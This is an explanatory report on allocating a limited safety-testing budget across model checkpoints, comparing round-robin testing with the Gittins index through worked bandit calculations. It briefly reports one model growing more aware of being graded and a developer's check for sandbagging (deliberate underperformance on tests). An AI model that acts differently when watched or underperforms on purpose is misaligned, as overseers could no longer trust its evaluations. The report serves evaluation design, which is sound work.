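# Allocating a safety-testing budget across model checkpoints: the Gittins index compared with round-robin testing

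## Checkpoints, safety tests and a limited budget

A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved at one point in training. A company that trains a large language model may end up with many checkpoints, several of which it could release, and it needs to know how safely each one behaves. In a safety test, it gives a checkpoint a harmful request, for example, or a long task with an opportunity to cheat, and scores what the checkpoint does. Tests take time and money, so the company has to divide a limited number of them among the checkpoints. The simplest method is round-robin testing, in which the checkpoints take turns and each gets an equal share. An alternative comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, the branch of probability that deals with repeated choices among options of unknown value. In this method, the evaluator computes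 a score called the Gittins index for each checkpoint and always tests the one with the highest score.

One training run yields several candidates because training changes the weights in many small steps, and developers save the weights at intervals, partly to guard against hardware failure and partly to compare versions. The stages of training also have different goals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes pre-training on broad data, then "mid-training" to improve particular knowledge and skills, then a final stage of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that includes training to refuse harmful requests. A developer can save checkpoints throughout that last stage.

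Training does not guarantee that the last checkpoint is the safest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that one model's awareness of being graded increased during training. Improvements can also have side effects. According to xAI, Grok 4.20 follows system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives the model) better than its predecessors, and therefore complies more often when a system prompt encourages misuse. It did so in 32% of the relevant audit scenarios, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1. These are released models, not checkpoints of one run, but the same trade-off could occur within a run.

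### How developers test their checkpoints

Developers report their tests in system cards, documents that accompany a model's release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026), the company generally evaluates several snapshots during training. It then determines the model's risk level from the release candidate's capabilities and the trend across the earlier snapshots.

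Some of the snapshots are "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic uses them because a refusal can hide what a model knows, for example about a pathogen. In the chemical and biological testing of Mythos 5.1, refusals interfered with the expert exercises and one set of automated tests, so several of those scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. A second set of automated tests, on the design of novel agents, ran on the final version. A summary a few pages earlier attributes all the evaluations to the final snapshot, and only the detailed account shows which checkpoint produced which score. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reported results from a helpful-only variant, on running a simulated covert influence campaign.

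OpenAI (2024) described a similar routine in the December 2024 system card for its reasoning model o1. The company ran evaluations throughout training and a final round before launch. From October to early December, outside red teamers, experts who try to provoke harmful behaviour, tested snapshots from different stages of training and safety mitigation. For its formal risk classification, OpenAI tested a near-final model with its safety training in place, and it warned that the production model's exact numbers might differ. OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* arranges the company's safeguards by stage and places alignment testing at internal deployment, before outside customers have access.

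xAI likewise evaluated the safety of Grok 4.20 throughout training, gave outside testers an early snapshot, and reported results for the final deployed checkpoint unless it stated otherwise. Outside testers can be a good way behind the release. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, it had an early snapshot. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, nearly seven weeks later.

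Developers disclose less about how many tests each snapshot received. xAI gives no breakdown. OpenAI and Anthropic, in the passages just described, match kinds of test to kinds of snapshot without giving counts. A partial breakdown exists for an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the model's system card on a check for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts at random from four snapshots (two partly trained, the final one and a helpful-only one). The number from each snapshot is not given, and the transcripts were only a sample of tests that Anthropic had already run. These accounts show that developers test several checkpoints, but not whether they divide the tests equally or by some other rule.

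### What one test costs

A test, in what follows, is one scored trial of one checkpoint on one item. Its price varies enormously with the item.

A one-line refusal prompt is among the cheapest tests. xAI uses several thousand such prompts in six languages, and a separate model grades whether Grok assisted or refused. Suppose the prompt takes 50 tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill) and the answer takes 200. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the prompt costs $0.0004 and the answer $0.008, for a total of less than one cent. Grading might double that, and a model that reasons at length before it answers would cost more, but 400 such tests still cost only a few dollars.

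A long agentic task, in which the model works through many steps with software tools, costs far more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports that running that model through an index of ten benchmarks cost $8,708.20, with a weighted average of $5.98 per task. Opus 5.5's tokens cost half as much as Fable 5.2's, so the refusal prompt above would cost $0.0042 on it, and an average index task costs as much as about 1,400 refusal prompts. At that average, 400 tasks would cost about $2,400. The index measures capability, not safety, but a safety test in which an agent works for an hour uses tokens in the same way.

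Repeating tests multiplies these costs. OpenAI gave o1 more than a hundred hacking challenges with 12 attempts at each, or over 1,200 attempts in total, and each attempt allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated behavioural audit that covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Running either in full on ten checkpoints would take ten times as much work as running it on one.

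Long tasks also take a lot of time to run. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI estimates from simulations that its model needs roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with about 75 for an earlier model. Running four hundred 40-minute tasks one after another would take about eleven days. An evaluator can shorten this by running many tasks at once. Round-robin makes that easy because the whole schedule is known in advance, but a rule that chooses each test based on the previous result has to wait for that result.

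Expert time is scarcer still. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in language models for a 16-hour exercise, which independent experts then graded. Its successor had larger exercises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from two scenarios with 16 participants each and a 16-hour limit, so the participants alone may have spent up to 512 hours. Anthropic notes that it may omit its most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. Developers seem very unlikely to repeat such an exercise on each of ten checkpoints.

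Time also limits outside evaluators. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and ran five tasks. METR (2026) also had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, but relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

### Ten checkpoints and 400 tests

For example, a developer might have ten release candidates and a budget for 400 equally priced tests. The budget is fixed, meaning that the developer sets the total in advance and must decide once it is spent. The ten checkpoints exclude helpful-only snapshots because nobody intends to release them.

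A checkpoint passes a test if it behaves safely and fails otherwise. Its safety score is the share of tests it passes. On AgentHarm, a set of explicitly malicious agentic tasks, xAI reports a violation rate of 0.30 for Grok 4.20, which corresponds to a safety score of 0.70. Some evaluations use graded ratings instead. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, and an evaluator would have to choose a cut-off to convert these ratings into passes and failures.

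Every checkpoint also has a true safety score, the share of tests it would pass if testing continued forever on the same pool of items. The developer can only estimate this score from a finite number of passes and failures, and each test of one checkpoint uses up a test that could have gone to another.

This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull of a lever brings a payoff and some information about that machine, and the gambler must choose between the machine that has paid best so far and others that may turn out to be better. Here each machine, or "arm", is a checkpoint, a pull is a test, and the payoff is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The standard version of the problem assumes that the arms are independent, so that a result on one gives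 no information about the others, but this assumption fits neighbouring checkpoints of a single run poorly.

Under round-robin, the developer cycles through checkpoints 1 to 10 in order 40 times, giving each checkpoint 40 tests. The method needs no statistics and treats every candidate alike, but 40 tests do not measure a safety score very precisely. Two checkpoints with true scores of 0.95 and 0.90 pass, on average, 38 and 36 of their 40 tests. By the binomial distribution, the worse checkpoint passes more tests than the better one about 14% of the time, and the two tie another 12%.

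If the developer knew that only these two checkpoints mattered and gave each 200 tests, the worse one would finish ahead only about 2% of the time. The developer does not know this at the start, but after a few rounds it might learn that some of the ten are plainly poor. Round-robin keeps testing those until the end, so each still receives a tenth of the budget.

### Updating on a pass and on a failure

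To use early results in this way, the evaluator needs to track what they imply about each checkpoint and how strongly. The usual method is to keep a posterior, which is the probability distribution over a checkpoint's true safety score, *p*, given the results so far. When each test result is a pass or a failure, the Beta distribution is the convenient choice. With parameters *a* and *b*, its density at *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1), and its mean is *a*/(*a*+*b*).

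The evaluator updates the distribution with Bayes' rule, multiplying it by the probability of the new result. A pass has probability *p*, so it raises the first exponent by one, and *a* becomes *a*+1. A failure has probability 1−*p*, so *b* becomes *b*+1. The distribution stays in the Beta family, so the evaluator only has to store two counters per checkpoint. The calculation assumes that every test of a checkpoint has the same chance of a pass regardless of earlier results, which is reasonable if the evaluator draws items at random from a large pool.

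An evaluator who has no view before testing can start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every score between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

| Results so far | Posterior | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 |
| One pass | Beta(2, 1) | 0.667 |
| One failure | Beta(1, 2) | 0.333 |
| 36 passes, 4 failures | Beta(37, 5) | 0.881 |
| The same, then a pass | Beta(38, 5) | 0.884 |
| The same, then a failure | Beta(37, 6) | 0.860 |

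The first result moves the mean by a sixth in either direction. After 40 tests, a single result moves it much less. A pass adds only 0.003 because the evaluator expected it, while a failure subtracts 0.020.

Beta(1, 1) is a rather pessimistic prior for refusal prompts, which recent models nearly always pass. An evaluator with good results from earlier models might start instead from Beta(19, 1), which has a mean of 0.95. One failure then lowers the mean to 0.905, and one pass raises it to 0.952. The larger the starting parameters, the more tests it takes to shift the mean, so a confident prior based on a previous model could hide a real decline in the new one for some time.

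The posterior also shows how uncertain an estimate is, which an average alone does not. Suppose an evaluator no longer gives checkpoints equal turns, and one checkpoint has passed 36 of 40 tests while another has passed all 3 of its tests. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the posteriors are Beta(37, 5) and Beta(4, 1), with means of 0.88 and 0.80. The first checkpoint has the higher mean, but the probability that its true score exceeds 0.95 is only about 5%, compared with 19% for the second. The evaluator has to weigh the higher mean against the wider uncertainty when choosing which checkpoint to test next, and the Gittins index is one way to combine both into a single number.

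## Deciding what the tests are for

The value of testing a checkpoint whose safety is uncertain depends on what the developer will do with the results. A team that repairs failures as it finds them needs a different schedule from a team that must pick one checkpoint for release, even if both have ten checkpoints and 400 tests.

### Five jobs and their objectives

A testing budget can serve at least five purposes. In the table, a limit is the highest failure rate the developer will accept, such as 10%.

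| Job | Quantity to optimise | Where the tests should go |
|---|---|---|
| Find failures to fix during testing | Number of failures found, a cumulative reward (maximise) | Mostly to the checkpoints that fail most |
| Choose one checkpoint to release | Simple regret (minimise) | Mostly to strong candidates that are hard to tell apart |
| Sort every checkpoint into pass or fail | Sorting errors (minimise) | Mostly to checkpoints near the limit |
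| Show that one named candidate is under a limit | Upper end of the interval around its failure rate (minimise) | All to that candidate |
| Chart how safety changes over training | Width of the widest interval (minimise) | Nearly equal shares, with more for checkpoints whose results vary most |

Cumulative reward is the total value that the evaluator collects during testing. It suits the first job because finding a failure is useful as soon as someone can start repairing it. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) studies a closely related problem, which statisticians call active search, where the aim is to find as many members of a desired class as possible with a fixed number of queries. Software engineers use similar rewards to decide which of a program's tests to run first. According to the review *Test Case Selection and Prioritization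 Using Machine Learning* (2021), reinforcement-learning methods for this task give the highest reward when the tests that fail come first.

A simple count of failures gives the tenth example of a known fault as much credit as the first, although the developer learns little from it. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) therefore gives more credit for finds in rare classes than for finds in classes already well covered. If this were applied to checkpoints, finding a fault in one would lower the value of finding it in the next, so the evaluator could no longer value each checkpoint separately.

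Simple regret is the best checkpoint's true score minus the true score of the checkpoint finally chosen. If the best checkpoint has a score of 0.95 and the developer releases one with 0.93, the simple regret is 0.02, whatever happened during testing. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use two kinds of trial to illustrate when losses during testing matter. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the test subjects are themselves patients, so every poor treatment does harm. A cosmetics company tests its creams before it sells any, so only the quality of the one it finally sells matters. Choosing a checkpoint before release is like the cosmetics trial.

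Bubeck and colleagues also proved that the two aims conflict. They measured losses during testing by cumulative regret, the sum over all tests of the gap between the best arm's true score and the tested arm's. The lower the cumulative regret a rule guarantees, the higher the lower bound on its simple regret. Rules with the lowest cumulative regret soon test weak arms only rarely, but simple regret falls fastest when every arm keeps receiving a fixed share of the tests. This result applies to large budgets. For small and moderate budgets, they found that rules designed for cumulative regret can still choose better than round-robin.

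*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) illustrates the size of this conflict with simulated trials of two treatments, with success rates of 30% and 50%, on 148 patients. Equal random allocation produced 59.2 successes on average and detected the difference in 80.9% of trials. The Gittins index produced 70.2 successes on average but detected the difference in only 36.4% of trials, because an average of just 19 patients received the worse treatment. This drop in detection overstates what a developer would lose, because a developer only has to name the better checkpoint, not show a statistically significant difference.

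Sorting checkpoints against a limit does not require ranking them. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare this kind of sorting to an exam and picking the best arms to a contest. In a near-optimal fixed schedule, the number of tests multiplied by the squared distance from the limit is the same for every arm. A checkpoint whose failure rate is 2 percentage points from the limit needs 25 times as many tests as one 10 points away. Their algorithm approximates this schedule without knowing the distances in advance. The whole sort counts as a failure if even one arm outside a small tolerance band lands on the wrong side. Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, instead minimise the expected number of misplaced arms, which suits a developer who can tolerate an occasional error.

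An evaluator who only needs to show that a named candidate's failure rate is under a limit has no reason to test other checkpoints. Giving the candidate all 400 tests, instead of its round-robin share of 40, makes the interval around that rate about a third as wide.

Round-robin comes closest to the ideal when the job is charting. *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2026) studies how to keep the widest confidence interval across all arms as narrow as possible. The best allocation gives each arm tests in proportion to its variance, which for a pass-or-fail test with safety score *p* is *p*(1−*p*). With two checkpoints scoring 0.95 and 0.70 and a budget of 400 tests, equal shares give 95% intervals of about ±3 and ±6 percentage points. Giving 74 tests to the safer checkpoint and 326 to the other makes both about ±5. Equal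 shares are almost optimal if all the checkpoints have similar scores.

### What counts as a reward

Computing the Gittins index requires a numerical reward for each test, which a safety evaluator can define in two opposite ways. Scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 makes the index favour checkpoints that look safe, while the reverse scoring makes it favour those that look unsafe.

Suppose checkpoint A has passed four tests and failed one, while checkpoint B has passed two and failed three. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, their posteriors are Beta(5, 2) and Beta(3, 4). Villar and colleagues tabulate the index for a discount factor of 0.99, which means that each test's reward counts 1% less than the previous test's. Their table uses successes as the reward, but the evaluator can use it for failures by swapping the two counts.

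| Checkpoint | Results | Index if a pass is the reward | Index if a failure is the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 passes, 1 failure | 0.872 | 0.509 |
| B | 2 passes, 3 failures | 0.649 | 0.770 |

If passes are the reward, the next test goes to A. Four failures in a row would lower A's index to 0.797, 0.730, 0.670 and then 0.617, and the evaluator would switch to B only after the fourth. If failures are the reward, the next test goes to B. Even if B passed three tests in a row, its index would be 0.576, still above A's 0.509, so the evaluator would keep testing B.

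The index favors uncertain checkpoints whether the reward is a pass or a failure. An untested third checkpoint has an index of 0.870 in both cases. It would almost tie with A when passes are the reward and rank ahead of B when failures are. This is convenient for a developer who repairs failures and saves a new checkpoint after each round of repairs, since the new checkpoint can join the pool at any time.

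Counting failures as the reward works well when the developer is looking for problems to repair, because each failure has some value to them. Counting passes works less well for choosing a release candidate, because nobody benefits from a pass during testing and the reward is only a stand-in for learning which checkpoint is best. Under suitable conditions, testing the checkpoint with the highest index maximises total discounted reward, but a developer choosing a release candidate isn't trying to maximise that total.

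An example from *Active Model Selection* (Madani, Lizotte and Greiner, 2004) illustrates the mismatch. The paper studies a learner who has a fixed number of trials, collects no reward during them and must then pick one model. Suppose one test remains, one checkpoint has failed its only test, and a second has failed both of its tests. Starting from Beta(1, 1), their mean scores are 1/3 and 1/4. Testing the first checkpoint cannot improve the choice, because even another failure would only lower its mean to that of the second. A pass for the second, however, would raise its mean to 2/5 and make it the better choice. The expected mean of the final choice is 0.350 if the last test goes to the second checkpoint, and 0.333 otherwise.

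When passes are the reward, the Gittins index is 0.701 for the checkpoint with one failure and 0.567 for the one with two, so it selects the less useful test. Correcting the index for the deadline does not help. With one test left, the finite-budget version that Villar and colleagues describe equals the mean pass rate, so it selects the same checkpoint.

For the other three jobs, the evaluator values passes and failures only for the precision they add. In sorting, for instance, an index that counts either passes or failures as the reward tends to send tests to the safest or the least safe checkpoints, although the hardest ones to sort are near the limit.

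### Several hazards at once

So far this report has given each checkpoint a single safety score, but developers test for many hazards, from hate speech to help with weapons. Suppose checkpoints X and Y face ten hazards, with equal numbers of tests on each. X fails 2% of the tests on every hazard. Y passes every test on nine hazards but fails 20% of the tests on help with biological weapons. Both have an average safety score of 0.98, although most developers would consider Y much more dangerous.

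A small budget makes the problem harder to see. With 40 tests per checkpoint, each hazard gets four. X has a 45% chance of passing all 40 and Y a 41% chance, so both could easily have perfect records.

The averages in published evaluations hide similar variation. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average safety score of 73.2% over ten domains, but individual scores ranged from 8.7% to 100%. Twelve of the twenty models had a perfect score in at least one domain. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports the share of cases with a severe safety risk separately from the average. All ten models had better average safety scores than the hospital ward, but every model had some cases with worrying scores. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models' advice in industrial settings, also reports separate measures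 because an average can hide such variation.

The simplest way to combine hazards is a **weighted sum**. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, bases its top-level grade on the percentage of unsafe responses across all hazards, which in effect weights each hazard by its number of prompts. It also grades each hazard separately. A developer could instead weight hazards by severity. If biological weapons counted ten times as much as each other hazard, X would still score 0.98 and Y would drop to 0.895. A weighted sum gives one number per test, so it works directly with the Gittins index, but someone has to decide how many minor failures equal one severe failure.

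A **veto** avoids that exchange rate by setting a limit for each hazard and rejecting any checkpoint that exceeds one. With a limit of 5% on every hazard, X passes and Y does not. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers analyse each systemic risk they identify and decide whether the risks are acceptable before release. If they are not, developers add safeguards and assess the model again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as repeating until the level of risk is acceptable across all the identified risks.

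A veto changes the allocation problem because the evaluator must choose a hazard as well as a checkpoint for each test. Cai and Kandasamy (2025) study this problem in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, using drug discovery as an example. A company wants the most potent drug that also meets limits on toxicity and solubility, and it can test each property separately. It can reject a drug for breaching one limit, but it must check every limit before clearing one. By their measure of difficulty, if five hazards are equally far from their limits, clearing a safe checkpoint takes five times as much testing as rejecting an unsafe one.

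Cai and Kandasamy also show that checking all the safety limits first wastes tests on arms that are borderline on safety but plainly poor in performance, while looking for the best performer first wastes tests separating strong arms that a quick safety check would have ruled out. Their algorithm rejects each arm on safety or performance, whichever is easier to establish. It aims to reach a chosen level of confidence with as few tests as possible, so its guarantee does not carry over directly to a fixed budget of 400 tests.

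A developer without agreed limits could compare checkpoints by their worst hazard score. Wang and Scarlett (2021), in *Max-Min Grouped Bandits*, look for the group of arms whose worst member has the highest mean. Each checkpoint would be a group, and each hazard an arm within it. X's worst score is 0.98 and Y's is 0.80, so this rule would choose X.

The last option is to keep the **Pareto set**, the checkpoints that no other beats on every measure. Both X and Y stay in it, since X is better on biological weapons and Y on the other nine hazards. This leaves the trade-off to the people who decide on the release, but their list can be long and include a dangerous candidate. In *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025) look for the Pareto set among only those arms that meet a minimum on each measure, a requirement that would remove Y.

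### Several objectives on a token budget

*Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Hong and colleagues, August 2026) applied such methods to language models. Each arm was a configuration that combined a model, a prompting strategy, a temperature (which controls randomness) and a limit on output length. There were 108 configurations for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 132 for PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The two objectives were accuracy and speed, not safety, and each evaluation used part of a token budget.

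The first of the two methods, CoHV-UCB, tries to collect as much value as possible during testing. It combines the objectives by hypervolume, which here is the product of the average scores. For each configuration, it adds a margin for uncertainty to each score, multiplies the results and divides by a low estimate of the cost, then tests the configuration with the highest ratio. The margin shrinks as results accumulate. Like the Gittins index, the method takes both promise and uncertainty into account, but it uses a different formula.

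Xue and colleagues measured the cumulative shortfall in hypervolume per unit of cost. At the largest budget, about 32 evaluations per configuration, CoHV-UCB reduced this shortfall by 64.7% on GSM8K and 83.2% on PIQA compared with round-robin. These gains are large, and the budget is close to the example's 40 tests per checkpoint, but they are gains in value collected during testing, which matters little to a developer choosing a release candidate. Hypervolume also gives little protection against a single severe failure when most scores are high. The products of the ten scores for X and Y are nearly tied, at 0.817 and 0.800.

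Their second method, CoPSI, is closer to a release decision because only its final answer counts. It searches for the Pareto set in phases. In each phase, it brings all the remaining configurations up to the same number of tests, then decides whether the one whose status is clearest belongs in the set. When Xue and colleagues tested it on a subset of 14 configurations, CoPSI got the Pareto set wrong 0.4% of the time on GSM8K at the largest budget, compared with 2.6% for equal allocation. On PIQA, the error rates at that budget were 14.8% for CoPSI and 27.0% for equal allocation.

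But that budget was about 5,000 evaluations per configuration. At the smallest budget, about 20 per configuration, CoPSI got the GSM8K set wrong 61% of the time and equal allocation 66%. Xue and colleagues note that equal allocation is competitive at such budgets because it does not commit to noisy early results. CoPSI's advantage appeared at smaller budgets on the full sets of configurations, where the researchers gave partial credit for an incomplete answer. With about ten evaluations per configuration, CoPSI scored 0.323 out of 1 on GSM8K and equal allocation scored 0.265. On PIQA, the scores were 0.250 and 0.148.

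## Computing the classical Gittins index

In the examples below, the evaluator wants to find failures and repair them, so a failed test earns a reward of 1 and a passed test earns 0. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the failure rate is Beta(*f*, *s*), where *f* is the number of failures plus 1 and *s* is the number of passes plus 1. Its mean, *f*/(*f*+*s*), is the expected reward of the next test.

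### Two equivalent definitions

*Gittins' Index Theorem* (Singla, 2022) gives a deterministic example. An arm pays 1 on the first pull, 10 on the second, 1 on each of the next two, and nothing after that. The discount factor is 1/2, so each reward counts half as much as it would have one pull earlier. A player who stops after one pull earns 1 in one unit of time, a ratio of 1. After two pulls, the discounted reward is 1 + 5 = 6 and the discounted time is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, a ratio of 4. Stopping after three pulls lowers the ratio to 3.57. The arm's Gittins index at the start is the best ratio, 4.

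When results are random, the player cannot sensibly choose a stopping time in advance, but can choose a stopping rule, which uses the results so far to decide whether to go on. Write β for the discount factor, *r*₀, *r*₁, … for the successive rewards, and τ for the number of tests that the rule runs before it stops. The first definition of the index is then

*G* = max over τ ≥ 1 of E[*r*₀ + β*r*₁ + … + β^(τ−1)*r*_(τ−1)] / E[1 + β + … + β^(τ−1)]

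E is the expected value under the evaluator's posterior. The numerator is the discounted reward up to the stopping time, and the denominator is the discounted time.

For an untested checkpoint with a uniform prior and β = 0.9, a few simple stopping rules give these ratios:

| When to leave the checkpoint | Discounted failures found | Discounted tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.000 | 10.000 | 0.500 |
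| After the first test if it is a pass, otherwise never | 3.500 | 5.500 | 0.636 |
| At the first pass, whenever it comes | 1.732 | 2.558 | 0.677 |
| At a pass in either of the first two tests, otherwise never | 2.825 | 4.150 | 0.681 |

The expected failure rate is 0.5, but an evaluator who can stop testing a checkpoint can find failures at a higher rate by stopping early when it seems safe and continuing when it seems unsafe. The best stopping rule achieves a rate of about 0.703, which is the Gittins index.

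The second definition replaces the other checkpoints with a sure payoff. Suppose the evaluator can collect λ at every step for as long as testing lasts, which is worth λ/(1−β) in total. The alternative is to test the checkpoint at least once and switch to the sure payoff later. The index is the λ at which both are equally good:

λ/(1−β) = max over τ ≥ 1 of E[*r*₀ + β*r*₁ + … + β^(τ−1)*r*_(τ−1) + β^τ × λ/(1−β)]

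The definitions agree because subtracting the last term from both sides leaves λ × E[1 + β + … + β^(τ−1)] on the left, which is the sure payoff that the evaluator gives up while testing. Dividing both sides by the expected discounted time then gives the ratio in the first definition. In Singla's example, two pulls at a sure payoff of 4 would bring in 4 + 2 = 6, which equals the arm's payoff.

Weber points out in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* that an evaluator who switches to the sure payoff has no reason to switch back, because they learn nothing more about the checkpoint after leaving it. The evaluator therefore only has to choose when to stop testing the checkpoint, which is much simpler than choosing among ten checkpoints at every step.

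*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) defines the sure payoff as a single lump sum instead of a payment at each step. The two versions differ only by the factor 1/(1−β), so an index of 0.703 per test at β = 0.9 corresponds to a lump sum of 7.03. The lump-sum form also works without discounting, so the index can be adapted to tests that have prices.

### What the discount factor means

With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure found on the second test counts 0.9 times as much as one found on the first, and a failure found on the eleventh counts 0.35 times as much. By the 41st test, the weight is below 0.02. With a factor of 0.99, the weight does not fall that low until about the 400th test.

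Discounting can also stand for a risk that testing ends early. Weber's *Bandit Processes and Index Policies* (2013) shows that a discount factor of β is equivalent to a chance of 1−β that the whole process ends after each play. An evaluator can expect ten tests, including the current one, when β is 0.9, and a hundred when it is 0.99. The ratio in the first definition is then the expected number of failures found before the evaluator leaves the checkpoint or testing ends, divided by the expected number of tests run in that time.

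The discount factor determines how much uncertainty raises a checkpoint's index. With a factor of 0, only the next test counts, and the index is the mean failure rate. As the factor rises, later tests count for more, so it becomes more valuable to discover that a checkpoint fails often. The index of an untested checkpoint rises from 0.500 at a factor of 0 to 0.703 at 0.9 and 0.870 at 0.99.

As an evaluator becomes more patient, the value they place on a checkpoint approaches its highest plausible failure rate. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) proves a precise version of this for normally distributed beliefs: as β approaches 1, the index approaches the β quantile of the evaluator's distribution, which is the 99th percentile at β = 0.99. The quantile is a poor approximation for a checkpoint with a uniform prior. At β = 0.90 and 0.99, the quantiles are 0.90 and 0.99,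 well above the actual indices of 0.703 and 0.870.

For now β is simply a given number. Choosing one for a budget that ends on a known date is a separate problem.

### The calculation for a pass-or-fail test

The sure-payoff definition leads directly to a calculation. Let *V*(*f*, *s*) be the most that the evaluator can expect to gain from a checkpoint in state (*f*, *s*), compared with taking the sure payoff λ from the start. Taking the sure payoff immediately gains 0. Running one more test gains the expected reward minus λ, plus the discounted value of whichever state comes next:

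*V*(*f*, *s*) = max{0, *m* − λ + β[*m* × *V*(*f*+1, *s*) + (1−*m*) × *V*(*f*, *s*+1)]}, where *m* = *f*/(*f*+*s*)

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of the current decision in terms of the values of the decisions that may follow it. The Gittins index is the smallest λ for which *V*(*f*, *s*) is 0.

The equation refers to ever later states, so the calculation has to stop somewhere. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, looks ahead a fixed number of tests, *N*, and assumes that the evaluator learns nothing after that. The algorithm is as follows:

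1. Start with an interval that must contain the index, such as the one from the mean failure rate to 1. Take its midpoint as the trial payoff λ.
2. For each state that the checkpoint could reach after *N* more tests, set *V* to max(0, *m* − λ)/(1−β). This is the value of testing forever at the mean failure rate or taking the sure payoff, whichever is better.
3. Work backwards with the Bellman equation, from the states after *N*−1 tests to the present one.
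4. If the present state has a positive *V*, testing beats the trial payoff and the index is higher than λ, so keep the upper half of the interval. Otherwise keep the lower half.
5. Repeat with the new midpoint until the interval is as narrow as required.

Steps 2 and 3 are backward induction, and the halving in steps 4 and 5 is bisection. Bisection works because if leaving is best at one sure payoff, it is also best at every higher one, as Scully and Terenin note.

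The calculation for an untested checkpoint with β = 0.9 and *N* = 2 is short enough to do by hand. The first interval runs from 0.5 to 1. At its midpoint, 0.75, *V* is 0, which leaves the interval from 0.5 to 0.75, with a midpoint of 0.625. Two tests ahead, only a checkpoint that has failed both tests has a mean above the trial payoff of 0.625. Its mean is 0.75, so its value is (0.75 − 0.625)/0.1 = 1.25. One test ahead, a checkpoint that has failed has a value of 0.667 − 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.667 × 1.25 = 0.792, and one that has passed has a value of 0. The untested checkpoint therefore has a value of 0.5 − 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.792 = 0.231. This is positive, so the index is above 0.625.

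The next midpoint is 0.6875, where *V* is 0 again. Further halving leads to 0.681, which matches the last row of the table of stopping rules. The two values agree because leaving at a pass in either of the first two tests is an evaluator's best rule when learning ends after two tests. Looking three tests ahead raises the answer to 0.695, and looking six ahead raises it to 0.700. The published value is 0.7029.

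How far ahead the calculation must look depends mostly on the discount factor. Edwards compared several values of *N* with a very long look-ahead, for an untested checkpoint with a uniform prior:

| Tests looked ahead | Error at β = 0.9 | Error at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0083 | 0.0374 |
| 60 | 0.0001 | 0.0283 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0176 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.0056 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 800 | 0 | 0.00001 |

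These errors are probably larger than they need to be. Edwards's formula for the final states has an extra factor of β^*N*, although the Bellman equation already discounts those states. Without that factor, a look-ahead of six tests at β = 0.9 has an error of 0.003, smaller than the error Edwards reports for twenty.

The calculation takes little compute. A look-ahead of 100 tests involves 5,151 states, and narrowing the interval from a width of 0.5 to 0.0001 takes 13 halvings, so one index requires about 67,000 small sums. Better starting bounds save a few halvings. Edwards takes the lower bound from a one-step look-ahead and the upper bound from the assumption that a single test would reveal everything. For the untested checkpoint, these bounds are 0.636 and 0.760.

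Edwards computed a table of 5,151 indices, each with a look-ahead of 200 tests and an accuracy of 0.0001, in just over four minutes on one processor. An evaluator could also calculate indices as needed, without a table. Each test changes the index of only the checkpoint tested, so a budget of 400 tests requires about 400 index calculations.

Small errors in the computed index do little harm, because they change the choice of checkpoint only when two indices are nearly equal, and choosing the wrong one then reduces the expected reward only slightly.

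### Four checkpoints at a discount factor of 0.9

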